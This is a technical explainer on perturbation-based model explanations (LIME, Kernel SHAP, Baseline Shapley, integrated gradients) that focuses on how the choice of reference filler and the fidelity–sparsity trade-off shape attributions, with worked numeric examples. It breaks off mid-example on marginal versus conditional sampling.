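# Explaining a Model's Prediction by Masking Its Parts: The Choice of Reference and the Trade-off Between Fidelity and Sparsity

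## How masking parts of an input explains a prediction

Perturbation methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes. If a classifier rates a film review as positive and the rating drops sharply when one word is removed, the rating depended on that word. These methods require only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, so they work on a random forest, a neural network, or a commercial system whose internals are secret. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best known of these methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

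To hide part of an input, an analyst has to put something in its place, because an image classifier requires a colour value for every pixel and a credit model requires a number in every column. The explanation also has to be short, since a complete account of how every part behaves in combination with every other would be about as hard to read as the model itself. Anyone designing a perturbation method therefore has to choose what replaces the hidden parts and how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and researchers disagree about both.

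### Terms

A *component* is a part that the analyst keeps or hides as a unit, such as a word, an image patch, or a table column. Components can also lie inside the model. For example, an attention head carries information between word positions in a language model, and researchers overwrite its output to measure how much the model's answer depends on it. Replacing a value in this way, usually one inside the network, is called *ablation*.

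A *mask* is a vector with one entry per component, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "replace". The *reference*, which many papers call a "baseline" or "null reference", is what replaces a component whose entry is 0. It can be a fixed value such as grey, a distribution to sample from, or a rule such as "delete the word". A bad reference can create an *off-distribution input*, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. For example, when grey squares cover parts of a photograph, the model's output may reflect the squares more than the loss of what they cover. If the way components are masked systematically pushes predictions in one direction, the effect is called *missingness bias*.

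A *surrogate* is a simple model, often a linear one, that the analyst fits to the original model's outputs on masked inputs. Its weights serve as the explanation. *Fidelity*, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does under a stated set of masks and a stated reference. People tend to leave out the masks and the reference, and the worked example below shows what goes wrong when they do. *Sparsity* is how few components the explanation uses. Two narrower measures of fidelity concern the chosen components as a group. *Sufficiency* is how well those components alone preserve the model's output, and *comprehensiveness* is how much masking them changes it.

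### LIME step by step

LIME distinguishes the model's input from a representation of it that a person can read. The input is a vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, such as a list of pixel values. The *interpretable representation* is a binary vector $x' \in \{0,1\}^{d'}$ with one entry per component, and every entry is 1 for the unaltered input. The components are distinct words for text and superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, for images. Even if a classifier converts words into embeddings (lists of numbers that no human can interpret), the explanation is still in words because the masking happens before the conversion.

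This first step limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". The tone is spread over the whole picture, so a list of which patches are present or absent cannot convey it.

LIME next draws $N$ masks $z'$. In the 2016 paper, it first picks how many components to keep in each mask, uniformly at random, and then which ones. The released LIME package samples slightly differently, depending on the type of data. For text, it picks a number of words to remove, from one to all of them, and collects 5,000 samples by default. For images, it hides each superpixel with probability 1/2 and collects 1,000 samples by default. With 60 superpixels, this hides between 20 and 40 of them in nearly every sample, so the model almost never receives a nearly complete image.

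Each mask then has to become a real input, because the model cannot run on a vector of zeros and ones. Let $r$ be the reference and $h_r$ the rule that fills the holes. In the simplest case, where each component has a fixed replacement,

$$[h_r(z')]_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } z'_i = 1,\\ r_i & \text{if } z'_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

The masked input is $z = h_r(z')$, and the model's output $f(z)$, typically the probability of the class in question, is the label the surrogate learns to predict. Each mask requires one run of the model. In 2016, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, and around ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

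LIME weights the samples by their proximity to the original. The paper uses an exponential kernel,

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean for images) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away. This is the "local" in the method's name: the surrogate should match the model near the input and may be wrong elsewhere. How local the result is depends on the settings. The LIME package computes cosine distance between masks, for images as well as text, and for a mask that keeps a share $p$ of the components this distance works out at $1-\sqrt{p}$. With the default kernel widths, a sample with half its components hidden then gets a weight of about 0.50, against 1 for the original. For the image with 60 superpixels this means that heavily damaged pictures, which make up nearly the whole sample, keep a good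 part of their influence on the fit.

The documentation for ELI5, a software library with its own implementation of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

What remains is a regression. The surrogate is $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, with one weight per component (the software adds an intercept), and the loss is the weighted squared error over the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of samples:

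$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

A second term, $\Omega(g)$, measures complexity. For a decision tree it could be the depth, and for a linear model the number of non-zero weights. The explanation is the surrogate that minimises the sum:

$$\hat g_x = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\big[\,\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)\,\big],$$

where $G$ is the class of permitted surrogates. The first term stands for fidelity and the second for brevity. In their experiments Ribeiro and colleagues make $\Omega$ infinite for any explanation with more than $K$ components and zero otherwise, which is a hard cap rather than a price per component. Finding the best $K$ components exactly is intractable. The paper approximates the answer by selecting $K$ of them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then refitting those $K$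 by least squares. By default the package adds components one at a time when the user wants six or fewer, keeps the largest weights when the user wants more, and finishes with a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights a little.

The output is easy to read. In an example that accompanies the package, a random forest assigns a newsgroup post to "atheism" with probability 0.57, and the explanation gives "Host" a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.12. Removing both words should therefore lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and when Ribeiro removed them, the result was close to that. Both words come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion, so the forest's test accuracy of 92.4% made it look better than it was.

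There is also some systematic evidence that the procedure finds the components a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each prediction to at most ten words, so they knew the true list of words behind each one. LIME recovered more than 90% of the listed words on average. A greedy procedure that deletes words one at a time did far worse on the decision trees, since removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output. This difference is a good argument for masking many components at once. However, the experiment is a weak test of the reference, because the classifiers took bags of words (which words occur, in no order) as input, and for such a model a document with a word missing is an ordinary document. The experiment also measured only recall, which does not penalise an explanation for listing words that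 the classifier ignored.

### Where the reference enters

The objective contains the model $f$, the surrogate $g$, the kernel $\pi_x$ and the penalty $\Omega$. The reference $r$ does not appear in it. It comes in one step earlier, when the analyst builds the masked inputs, and from there it reaches the regression by two routes. It determines the labels $f(z)$, and in the paper's version it can also shift the sample weights, because $\pi_x(z)$ depends on the distance between the original and the filled-in input. (The package measures distance between masks for text and images, so there the reference acts through the labels alone.) Written out in full, the paper's loss is

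$$\mathcal{L}_r(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x\big(h_r(z')\big)\,\big(f(h_r(z')) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

Two analysts can therefore agree on the model, the input, the masks, the kernel and $K$, and still solve different regression problems because one fills the masked parts with grey and the other with black. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) restates the objective ten years later with the same symbols, still leaving out $r$, and mentions the perturbation strategy as one of several sensitive settings, along with the kernel width and the distance measure. The paper lists fourteen variants of LIME, including its own. Several of these, such as MeLIME and DLIME, keep the linear surrogate but change how the perturbed inputs are generated, which suggests that much of the practical difficulty lies in that step, even though the objective has no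 symbol for it.

For text, the 2016 paper refers only to the presence or absence of a word, so the reference in practice depends on how the software removes words. The LIME package by default deletes every occurrence of the chosen words, so that "I hate this movie" yields "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". If the user specifies that word order matters, the package instead replaces each removed word with the placeholder UNKWORDZ. The two methods should have nearly the same effect on a bag-of-words classifier. They differ for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, because deletion shifts every later word, whereas a placeholder keeps the positions but adds a string that may not have been in the model's training data.

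Other libraries handle this differently. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* wraps the same package but replaces words by default, where the original deletes them. According to a comment in the code of ferret, a library for explaining transformer models, results differ depending on whether one masks tokens (the word pieces such models work with) or removes them, and the developers leave the choice to the user. In the SHAP package, a separate "masker" object supplies the filler for text, and the user can set its mask token. These are sensible engineering decisions, but a reader told only that "we ran LIME on the sentence" cannot know whether words were deleted or replaced.

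For images, the paper greys out the hidden superpixels. The package fills each one with its own mean colour unless the user supplies a single colour for all of them. Mean colour makes the pictures less jarring, but a patch of even blue sky hardly changes when its own average replaces it, so its weight will be near zero even if the model depends heavily on sky.

Tables need another rule, since a column has no obvious "absent" state. According to a description in the package's code, LIME perturbs a numerical column by drawing from a standard normal distribution and rescaling the draw with the column's mean and standard deviation in the training data. For a categorical column, it draws values at their training frequencies and marks the component as present when the draw matches the row being explained. LIME therefore draws the value first and derives the mask from it, which reverses the usual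 order. The numerical draws centre on the average row of the training data, which may be far from the row being explained. Ribeiro knew the sampling could be improved, and the package's list of planned work includes better ways to sample around a data point in a table, possibly through some form of conditional sampling (drawing a column's value based on the others).

### Shapley values and the three choices

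A linear fit is one way of turning many masked outputs into one number per component. The main alternative comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the 1950s as a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the components in the set $S$ are kept and the reference replaces all the others. The *Shapley value* of component $i$ is

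$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d'-|S|-1)!}{d'!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d'$ components. The bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins a set that is already present, and the fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly that set precedes $i$. So the formula gives the average effect of adding the component, over every order in which the components could arrive. The values add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the output on the real input minus the output when the reference has replaced everything. A change of reference thus changes the very total that the components have to share out.

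A set of $d'$ components has $2^{d'}$ subsets, so computing Shapley values exactly is infeasible for a long text. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates them by solving a weighted regression of the same form as LIME's. Its kernel gives the most weight to masks that keep almost none or almost all of the components.

LIME and Kernel SHAP look like rivals, and in one respect they are. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that they share most of their design with each other and with two dozen further methods. In their framework a removal-based explanation consists of three choices:

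1. how to remove components from the model (put in default values, draw from a distribution, train a separate model without them);
2. which behaviour of the model to explain (one prediction, the loss on one prediction, the loss over a whole dataset);
3. how to summarise the results (remove each component singly, fit an additive model, compute Shapley values, pick out a subset with a high or low value).

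The three choices are independent, and a method is fully specified only when all three are fixed. Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods into this scheme and build more than 60 new ones by recombining the options. LIME appears twice because it replaces removed components with default values in images but with draws from a replacement distribution in tables. Both versions explain the prediction and summarise with an additive model. Kernel SHAP also explains the prediction, but it draws replacements from the data and summarises with Shapley values. If LIME and Kernel SHAP give different answers on a table, we cannot tell from that comparison whether the removal or the summary is responsible, because both differ.

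Choosing a reference is the first item on the list. The trade-off between fidelity and sparsity belongs to the third, because it arises only when we condense the model's outputs on masked inputs into something a person can read.

### A worked example: "not bad film"

In an example with invented numbers, a sentiment model receives the three-word review "not bad film" and outputs the probability that the review is positive. The word "film" has no effect, so the eight possible masks produce only four different outputs, each of them twice. Of the words "not" and "bad", keeping neither gives 0.5, keeping only "not" gives 0.4, keeping only "bad" gives 0.1, and keeping both gives 0.8.

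The model has evidently picked up negation. "Bad" is damning by itself and harmless after "not".

Now fit a linear surrogate with all eight masks weighted equally. (The text defaults of the LIME package would weight them at 1, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003 for zero, one, two and three words removed. Equal weights keep the arithmetic clean.) Under equal weights, each word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

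$$w_{\text{not}} = \frac{0.4+0.8}{2} - \frac{0.5+0.1}{2} = 0.30, \qquad w_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.1+0.8}{2} - \frac{0.5+0.4}{2} = 0 .$$

"Film" also gets 0, and the intercept is 0.30. The explanation has a single word in it, "not", with a weight of 0.30.

The usual yardstick for the fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The LIME package returns a weighted version with every explanation, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the plain one as their definition of fidelity:

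$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \big(f(z_j) - g(z'_j)\big)^2}{\sum_j \big(f(z_j) - \bar f\,\big)^2},$$

with $\bar f$ the mean output. It equals 1 for a perfect match and drops below zero for a surrogate that does worse than a constant. Here the surrogate predicts 0.6 whenever "not" is present and 0.3 whenever it is absent, and so misses every output by 0.2. Over the four distinct cases the squared errors sum to 0.16 and the squared deviations from the mean of 0.45 sum to 0.25, which gives $R^2 = 1 - 0.16/0.25 = 0.36$.

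The low score is accurate. The zero for "bad" is the average of two large effects that cancel, because adding "bad" lowers the output by 0.4 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is present. No linear surrogate can represent this interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear for a faithful explanation even close to the input, and they suggest estimating the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user.

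The same four outputs can give very different explanations, depending on how they are summarized. Shapley values match the regression here, at 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad", because only two components have any effect. With three or more that interact, the two methods generally give different values. Removing one word at a time from the full review instead gives a drop of 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". An explanation consisting only of the word "not" scores well on comprehensiveness, because masking the word lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1, but poorly on sufficiency, because the word alone gives only 0.4.

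Suppose the analyst switches to a different filler, and the model's output with both words replaced drops from 0.5 to 0.1, perhaps because strings full of the new filler resemble junk reviews in the training data. A real change of filler would probably also change the outputs for "not" only and "bad" only, but we hold those fixed to isolate the effect of this drop. The table compares the best one-word surrogate, built on "not", under each filler.

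| Words kept | Output, old filler | Surrogate, old filler | Output, new filler | Surrogate, new filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The linear weights become 0.50 for "not" and 0.20 for "bad". The weight of "bad" was zero before and is now mildly positive, which is strange for a negative word. The Shapley values also become 0.50 and 0.20, since the total they divide between the words has grown from 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For the explanation that uses only "not", the squared errors now sum to 0.08 and the squared deviations to 0.33, so its $R^2$ is $1 - 0.08/0.33$, or about 0.76. The surrogate that uses both words has an $R^2$ of about 0.88.

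The fidelity score has more than doubled, although the model, the review and the one-word explanation are the same as before. The errors shrank because the new filler makes the outputs more nearly additive, and the variation to be explained grew because the outputs for the empty and full reviews are now further apart. An $R^2$ of 0.76 under one reference and an $R^2$ of 0.36 under another are scores on two different sets of outputs, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation or filler is better. Comparisons within a single reference and a single set of masks are sound. For example, under the old filler, "not" at 0.36 is a better one-word summary than "bad" at 0. An analyst who picked the filler by its score would choose the new one here, and would score higher still, about 0.78 with "not" alone, using a filler that drove the output for the emptied review down to 0, but that gain would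 come entirely from how the model responds to the filler.

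## The case for a fixed neutral replacement

The simplest reference is a fixed value for each component, such as black for a hidden pixel or the column average for a hidden table entry. Its advantages are mostly practical. Each mask requires only one run of the model, whereas a randomly drawn reference requires several runs per mask to average out the random variation. Two analysts with the same model and the same masks get the same outputs. Anyone who doubts an explanation can also inspect the masked inputs behind it, since each mask produces exactly one.

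All of this holds for any constant, even a poorly chosen one. The view also requires the constant to be neutral, meaning that the model responds to it as it would to missing information. The usual candidates are based on quite different ideas of what it means for information to be missing.

### The usual values

Zero is a very common choice, and its meaning depends on how the data are coded. In a pixel, it is black. In a table column that the analyst has standardised (shifted to mean zero and rescaled to unit variance), it is the average. In a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is one of the categories, so it does not represent missing information, as *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) points out. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model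 that has correctly learned to associate very low blood sugar with danger. A level of zero would be fatal, so the model would treat a value meant to represent missing information as a sign of danger.

Replacing masked pixels with grey avoids both ends of the brightness scale and assumes that a mid-range pixel carries little information, though grey patches can still cause missingness bias. Replacing a feature with its dataset mean assumes that the typical value is uninformative. This is reasonable for height, but the mean of a yes/no column might be 0.3, a value that no row contains.

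People also use blurring as a neutral replacement, although only the rule is fixed and the filler depends on the picture. They assume that the information lies in the fine detail. Flat regions barely change under a blur, so the explanations tend to favour edges and texture. Blurring suits tables badly because the order of the columns is usually arbitrary, so a column has no natural neighbours to blur with.

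For text, the options include a padding token (the filler that brings short inputs up to a common length), an unknown-word token, a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding, and plain deletion. Padding normally comes at the end of a text, so a padding token in mid-sentence is unusual. An unknown-word token still shows that a word was there. Deletion often leaves natural-looking text, but that text has its own meaning. Deleting "not" from the review "not bad film" leaves "bad film", which is an ordinary negative review.

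The ranking of these options can change from one model to the next. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to tell well-nested strings of brackets from corrupted ones. They checked whether methods that score pairs of symbols gave high scores to the pairs that the grammar links. For this test, 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The zero vector scored 0.47 to 0.68, depending on the method. Swapping each hidden bracket for one of the other type, which is also a fixed rule, scored 1.00 or slightly less with three of the five methods. But English has no equivalent of that swap. On RoBERTa, a transformer that they used to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, the zero vector was among the best references, scoring up to 0.75. The padding token beat it under one scoring method (0.76 against 0.70) and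 lost under the other three. The RoBERTa results are weaker evidence than the bracket results because they measure agreement with a parse of the sentence, and nobody knows how far RoBERTa relies on such structure.

One can also search for a constant instead of using a standard one. In 2020, for example, Izzo and colleagues proposed using a point on the model's decision boundary.

### Baseline Shapley

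Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the best theoretical argument for a fixed reference. People often justify Shapley values by a uniqueness theorem, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates: Shapley's formula is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies four axioms. However, the theorem takes the function $v(S)$ as given. A model supplies only $f$, and the analyst has to build $v$ from it, which different methods do in different ways and with very different results. Sundararajan and Najmi favour the plainest construction, which takes every masked component from one fixed input $r$ and which they call *Baseline Shapley*:

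$$v(S) = f\big(x_S;\, r_{D \setminus S}\big).$$

They mainly criticize a version that averages the model's output over the training rows that match the input on the kept columns. Suppose a model has two columns, $a$ and $b$, and computes $b^2$, ignoring $a$. Nearly all training rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and we want to explain a rare row, (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5. If we keep only $a = 5$ or only $b = 5$, the only matching row is the rare one, with an output of 25, so $a$ seems to raise the output as much as $b$ does, and each column gets a credit of about 11.25. Under Baseline Shapley, with (1, 1) as the reference, $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets 24.

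Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in real data. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to records from 442 patients that used three of the ten columns. The averaging version gave credit to the seven unused columns, while Baseline Shapley gave them none. An auditor checking that a lending model ignores a protected attribute would get a false alarm from the averaging version.

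Baseline Shapley has six properties that Sundararajan and Najmi consider desirable, all stated in terms of the model $f$ itself:

- *Dummy*: a component that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Efficiency*: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(r)$.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. For a random forest, this means averaging over the trees.
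- *Symmetry*: if the model treats two components interchangeably, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal credit.
- *Affine scale invariance*: converting a column from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes nothing, provided we convert the reference too.
- *Demand monotonicity*: if the output never falls as a component's value rises, raising that value never lowers its attribution.

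Under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that has all six. *Explaining Risks* (2025) adopts it for financial models because it preserves axioms better than other variants of the Shapley value.

Which method is unique depends on the properties we require. If we replace demand monotonicity with *proportionality*, the unique method is *integrated gradients* instead of Baseline Shapley. Proportionality means that when the model depends only on the sum of the components and the reference is zero, credit is proportional to the components' values. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with values 5 and 1 and a reference of zero, Baseline Shapley gives credits of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of the values.

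A more serious limitation is that all six properties take $r$ as given. An analyst who always fills in zero will get different attributions for the same temperature data in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Scale invariance does not prevent this, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures, so the analyst has changed the reference without noticing. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that choosing and interpreting the reference is an extra burden on the user, and that sometimes no choice is compelling. They also concede that Baseline Shapley is likely to run the model on less realistic inputs than integrated gradients does, such as photographs that mix black pixels with real ones.

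### Components that already match the reference

Integrated gradients moves the whole input in a straight line from the reference to the original and adds up how strongly the output responds to each component on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The factor in front is the component's difference from the reference. For a black pixel and a black reference it is zero, so the pixel gets no credit however steep the gradient is. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with Inception V4, an image network that correctly recognises a killer whale, where the attributions leave out the black parts of the whale. A reference of any other constant colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour.

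Baseline Shapley also gives a black patch zero attribution when the baseline is black, though it doesn't multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. Replacing a black patch with black leaves the picture unchanged, so every term in the average is zero.

Integrated gradients gives no importance to a component that already equals its reference value. The method's inventors knew this and regarded it as part of what a reference means, since a component that is already "absent" has nothing to contribute. That view is consistent, but it isn't much help to a doctor. If a patient really had a blood sugar of zero, a zero reference would give no importance to the most urgent number on the chart.

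The blind spot can also hide a fault in the model. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner gave away the answer, because it was set to $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$. The network relied heavily on that corner. For the digit 0 the corner is black, so a black reference would assign it no importance on any image of a 0. Sturmfels and colleagues used the network to show something else, that a simple edge detector produced maps that looked more sensible than the accurate ones, because people expect the strokes of the digit to matter. Choosing the reference whose maps look most convincing is therefore risky.

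### Tests on images and tables

One way to avoid the blind spot is to set each pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its original value. Sturmfels and colleagues call this the *maximum distance* reference and object that it contains a lot of information about the original image, so it hardly represents absence. They compared it with blur, two kinds of random noise and draws from the training images. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they ranked the pixels with each reference, replaced the top-ranked pixels, and measured how far the output for the true class fell.

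When Sturmfels and colleagues compared references, training images and uniform noise beat most of the others. Blur did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the score depends partly on whether the explanation and the test use the same filler. In a second test, they covered a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the references then performed about the same, and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture. They declined to name a best reference. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that rankings of whole explanation methods also depend heavily on the filler used in the test.

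Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tabular data sets, covering human movement, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and criminal defendants (COMPAS). They applied the attribution methods integrated gradients, DeepLift and DeepSHAP to a neural network with one hidden layer, and Kernel SHAP to a support vector machine. For each reference, they masked the top-ranked columns with random noise and recorded the fall in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that remains valid when one class is much larger than the other. A steeper fall means the explanation found more important columns.

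No reference performed best throughout. On average, a constant did about as well as blur, Gaussian noise around the input, or samples from the training data. Uniform noise and maximum distance did worse, and often did little or no better than a random control. On the fraud data, all the references performed equally well. Uniform noise had been one of the stronger references for images, so results from one kind of data may not hold for another. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform samples can fall far outside the range of realistic table rows.

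This is decent evidence for constants, but Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous columns. If their constant was zero, the usual choice, it was also the mean, so the result is limited evidence about zero in raw data. The study is also a weak test of their warning about categories coded as numbers, because three of the five data sets had only continuous columns. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reports less encouraging results for integrated gradients. A reference of all zeros was generally worse than one made of each feature's minimum, and both were often close to random guessing on practical tasks such as spotting spurious features.

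### Zero against the mean in physics models

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) compares two replacements for masked inputs, and its results seem at first to show that the choice hardly matters. The method explains neural operators, which are networks that predict the solution of a physical equation from an input field. The components are the cells of a grid, and a second network, the explainer, learns to output their Shapley values in one pass. Stiller and colleagues mostly set masked cells to zero, but for two equations they also tried the average of the field being explained. One equation describes Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through a porous material, and its input is the permeability at each point. The other describes diffusion–sorption, in which a substance spreads through a material and sticks to it. They measured fidelity as a weighted $R^2$ over 10,000 random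 masks, and the table gives the medians for their explainer.

| Equation | Grid cells | $R^2$, zero | $R^2$, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 64 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
| Darcy flow | 1,024 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 64 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 1,024 | 0.994 | 0.915 |

Stiller and colleagues conclude that the reference does not meaningfully affect fidelity. The lower figure in the last row seems to come from a weakness in the trained explainer, because integrated gradients scores 1.000 in the same setting.

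Yet the two references give unrelated explanations. On the 1,024-cell grid, the median correlation between attributions under the zero reference and those under the mean reference is −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for diffusion–sorption. The attributions are Shapley value estimates based on 300,000 model runs each. Estimation error is unlikely to explain the low correlations, because integrated gradients, computed separately, correlates with these estimates at 0.95 or more in all four cases.

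The two references give different explanations in Darcy flow because a cell with zero permeability blocks the fluid. Under the zero reference, the credit therefore goes to the cells around the point of interest, which control the flow into it. Under the mean reference, fluid can pass everywhere and the whole field contributes. Each reference had its own explainer and its own masked inputs, so the $R^2$ values cannot be compared, just as those for the two fillers in the "not bad film" example cannot. Their similarity is not evidence that an analyst can use either reference.

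### When the choice matters

The choice of reference sometimes makes little difference. If a model is linear, with weight $w_i$ on component $i$, Baseline Shapley gives that component $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. Changing the reference shifts the component's attribution by the same amount for every input, so the difference between two loan applicants' attributions stays the same, although the ranking of columns for a single applicant can change. The candidate references can also coincide. Zero is the mean of a standardised column, and Stiller and colleagues note that zero and the mean are nearly the same for their heat fields, which average close to zero.

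The choice of filler matters a great deal when the filler has a meaning, as zero permeability does, or when the input is close to the filler. It also matters when components interact, because the credit for one depends on what replaces the others. An analyst should expect some of this with most modern networks. In simulations on synthetic tables, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces most of the disagreement between attribution methods to their different references, and finds that an analyst can make favoured columns look important by choosing suitable reference values.

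That possibility of manipulation weakens the claim that a fixed value is open to inspection, unless the analyst publishes the value. Stiller and colleagues recommend reporting it with every attribution. An analyst who is unsure whether the choice matters can also compute the explanation under two plausible constants and compare the attributions. In Darcy flow, that comparison would have exposed the problem, which the $R^2$ did not reveal.

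## The case for drawing replacements from data

In a table of 10,000 loan applicants, any row could serve as the reference. A fixed reference uses one row, or an average that may match no applicant. The analyst can instead fill the masked columns with values from many rows, run the model on each filled-in version, and average the outputs. There is then no need to argue that a particular value is neutral. Supporters of this approach agree on the averaging but disagree about which rows the values should come from.

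### Averaging over replacements

The extra computation depends on how precise the average has to be. The average's random error falls with the square root of the number of rows drawn per mask, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. An explanation with 1,000 masks and 100 draws per mask needs 100,000 runs, compared with 1,000 for a fixed reference.

In return, the analyst gets the model's average output over real values instead of its output at one artificial point. For the yes/no column with a mean of 0.3, about seven in ten replacements are "no" and three in ten are "yes", and none is the impossible 0.3. Covert and colleagues point out that filling in the mean matches the average over real rows only if the model is linear and the columns are independent. If a model squares a standard normal column, for example, filling in the mean gives an output of 0, while averaging the outputs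 over real values gives 1.

Averaging also reduces the blind spot of fixed references. Most training photographs are not black where the input has a black patch, so the patch receives some credit in most draws.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that averaging can break symmetry. Suppose a model adds two columns, each either 1 or 2, and we want to explain a row with 2 in both. If the first column is 2 in 90% of rows and the second in 10%, the first gets a credit of 0.1 and the second 0.9, even though the model treats them identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that this is sensible, because the value farther from its mean pushes the output farther from the average. The reply is convincing if the user wants to know why this row's output differs from that of other rows.

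### Marginal and conditional sampling

Let $r$ be a row drawn at random from the data, and let $S$ again be the set of kept components. *Marginal sampling* fills the masked components from $r$ whatever the kept ones are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(x_S;\, r_{D \setminus S})\big].$$

*Conditional sampling* uses only rows that agree with the input on the kept components:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(x_S;\, r_{D \setminus S}) \,\big|\, r_S = x_S\big].$$

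Suppose the input is a 19-year-old loan applicant, and the analyst keeps the age and masks the years of employment. Marginal sampling may fill in 30 years, because many applicants have worked that long. Conditional sampling draws from the employment records of 19-year-olds. The two methods give the same answer if the kept and masked columns are independent. The analyst has to choose between them whether the rows come from the whole data set or from a comparison group that the user picks.

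Much of the confusion about the two goes back to Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined its value function by conditional sampling, but this was hard to compute, so their software approximated it with marginal sampling. Later papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

Marginal Shapley values are the average of the Baseline Shapley values computed with each row of the data as the reference. A column that the model never uses has a Baseline Shapley value of zero for every reference, so its marginal Shapley value is also zero.

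Conditional sampling is harder to carry out because matching rows are scarce. Ten yes/no columns already have 1,024 possible combinations, and two rows almost never agree exactly on a continuous column. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose four ways of estimating the conditional distribution:

- fit a multivariate normal distribution to the table, which gives simple formulas for the conditional mean and spread;
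- keep each column's own distribution and use the normal model only for the dependence between columns (a Gaussian copula);
- use real rows, weighted by how close they are to the input on the kept columns;
- use nearby rows when the mask keeps few columns, and one of the two fitted distributions when it keeps many.

The third method has a bandwidth setting that controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. As the bandwidth grows, the weights become equal and the method turns into marginal sampling. The fourth method is needed because fewer rows are nearby when a mask keeps more columns. In their experiments with ten columns, Aas and colleagues switched to a fitted distribution when a mask kept more than three columns.

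### A worked example with two correlated columns

Suppose a model returns its first column and ignores its second, so $f(x) = x_1$. Both columns are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.8, and we want to explain the row (1, 1). If only the second column is known, the expected value of the first is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The two versions differ only when the second column alone is known.

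| Columns kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With two columns, the Shapley value is the average of two effects: adding the column to nothing, and adding it to the other column. Under marginal sampling,

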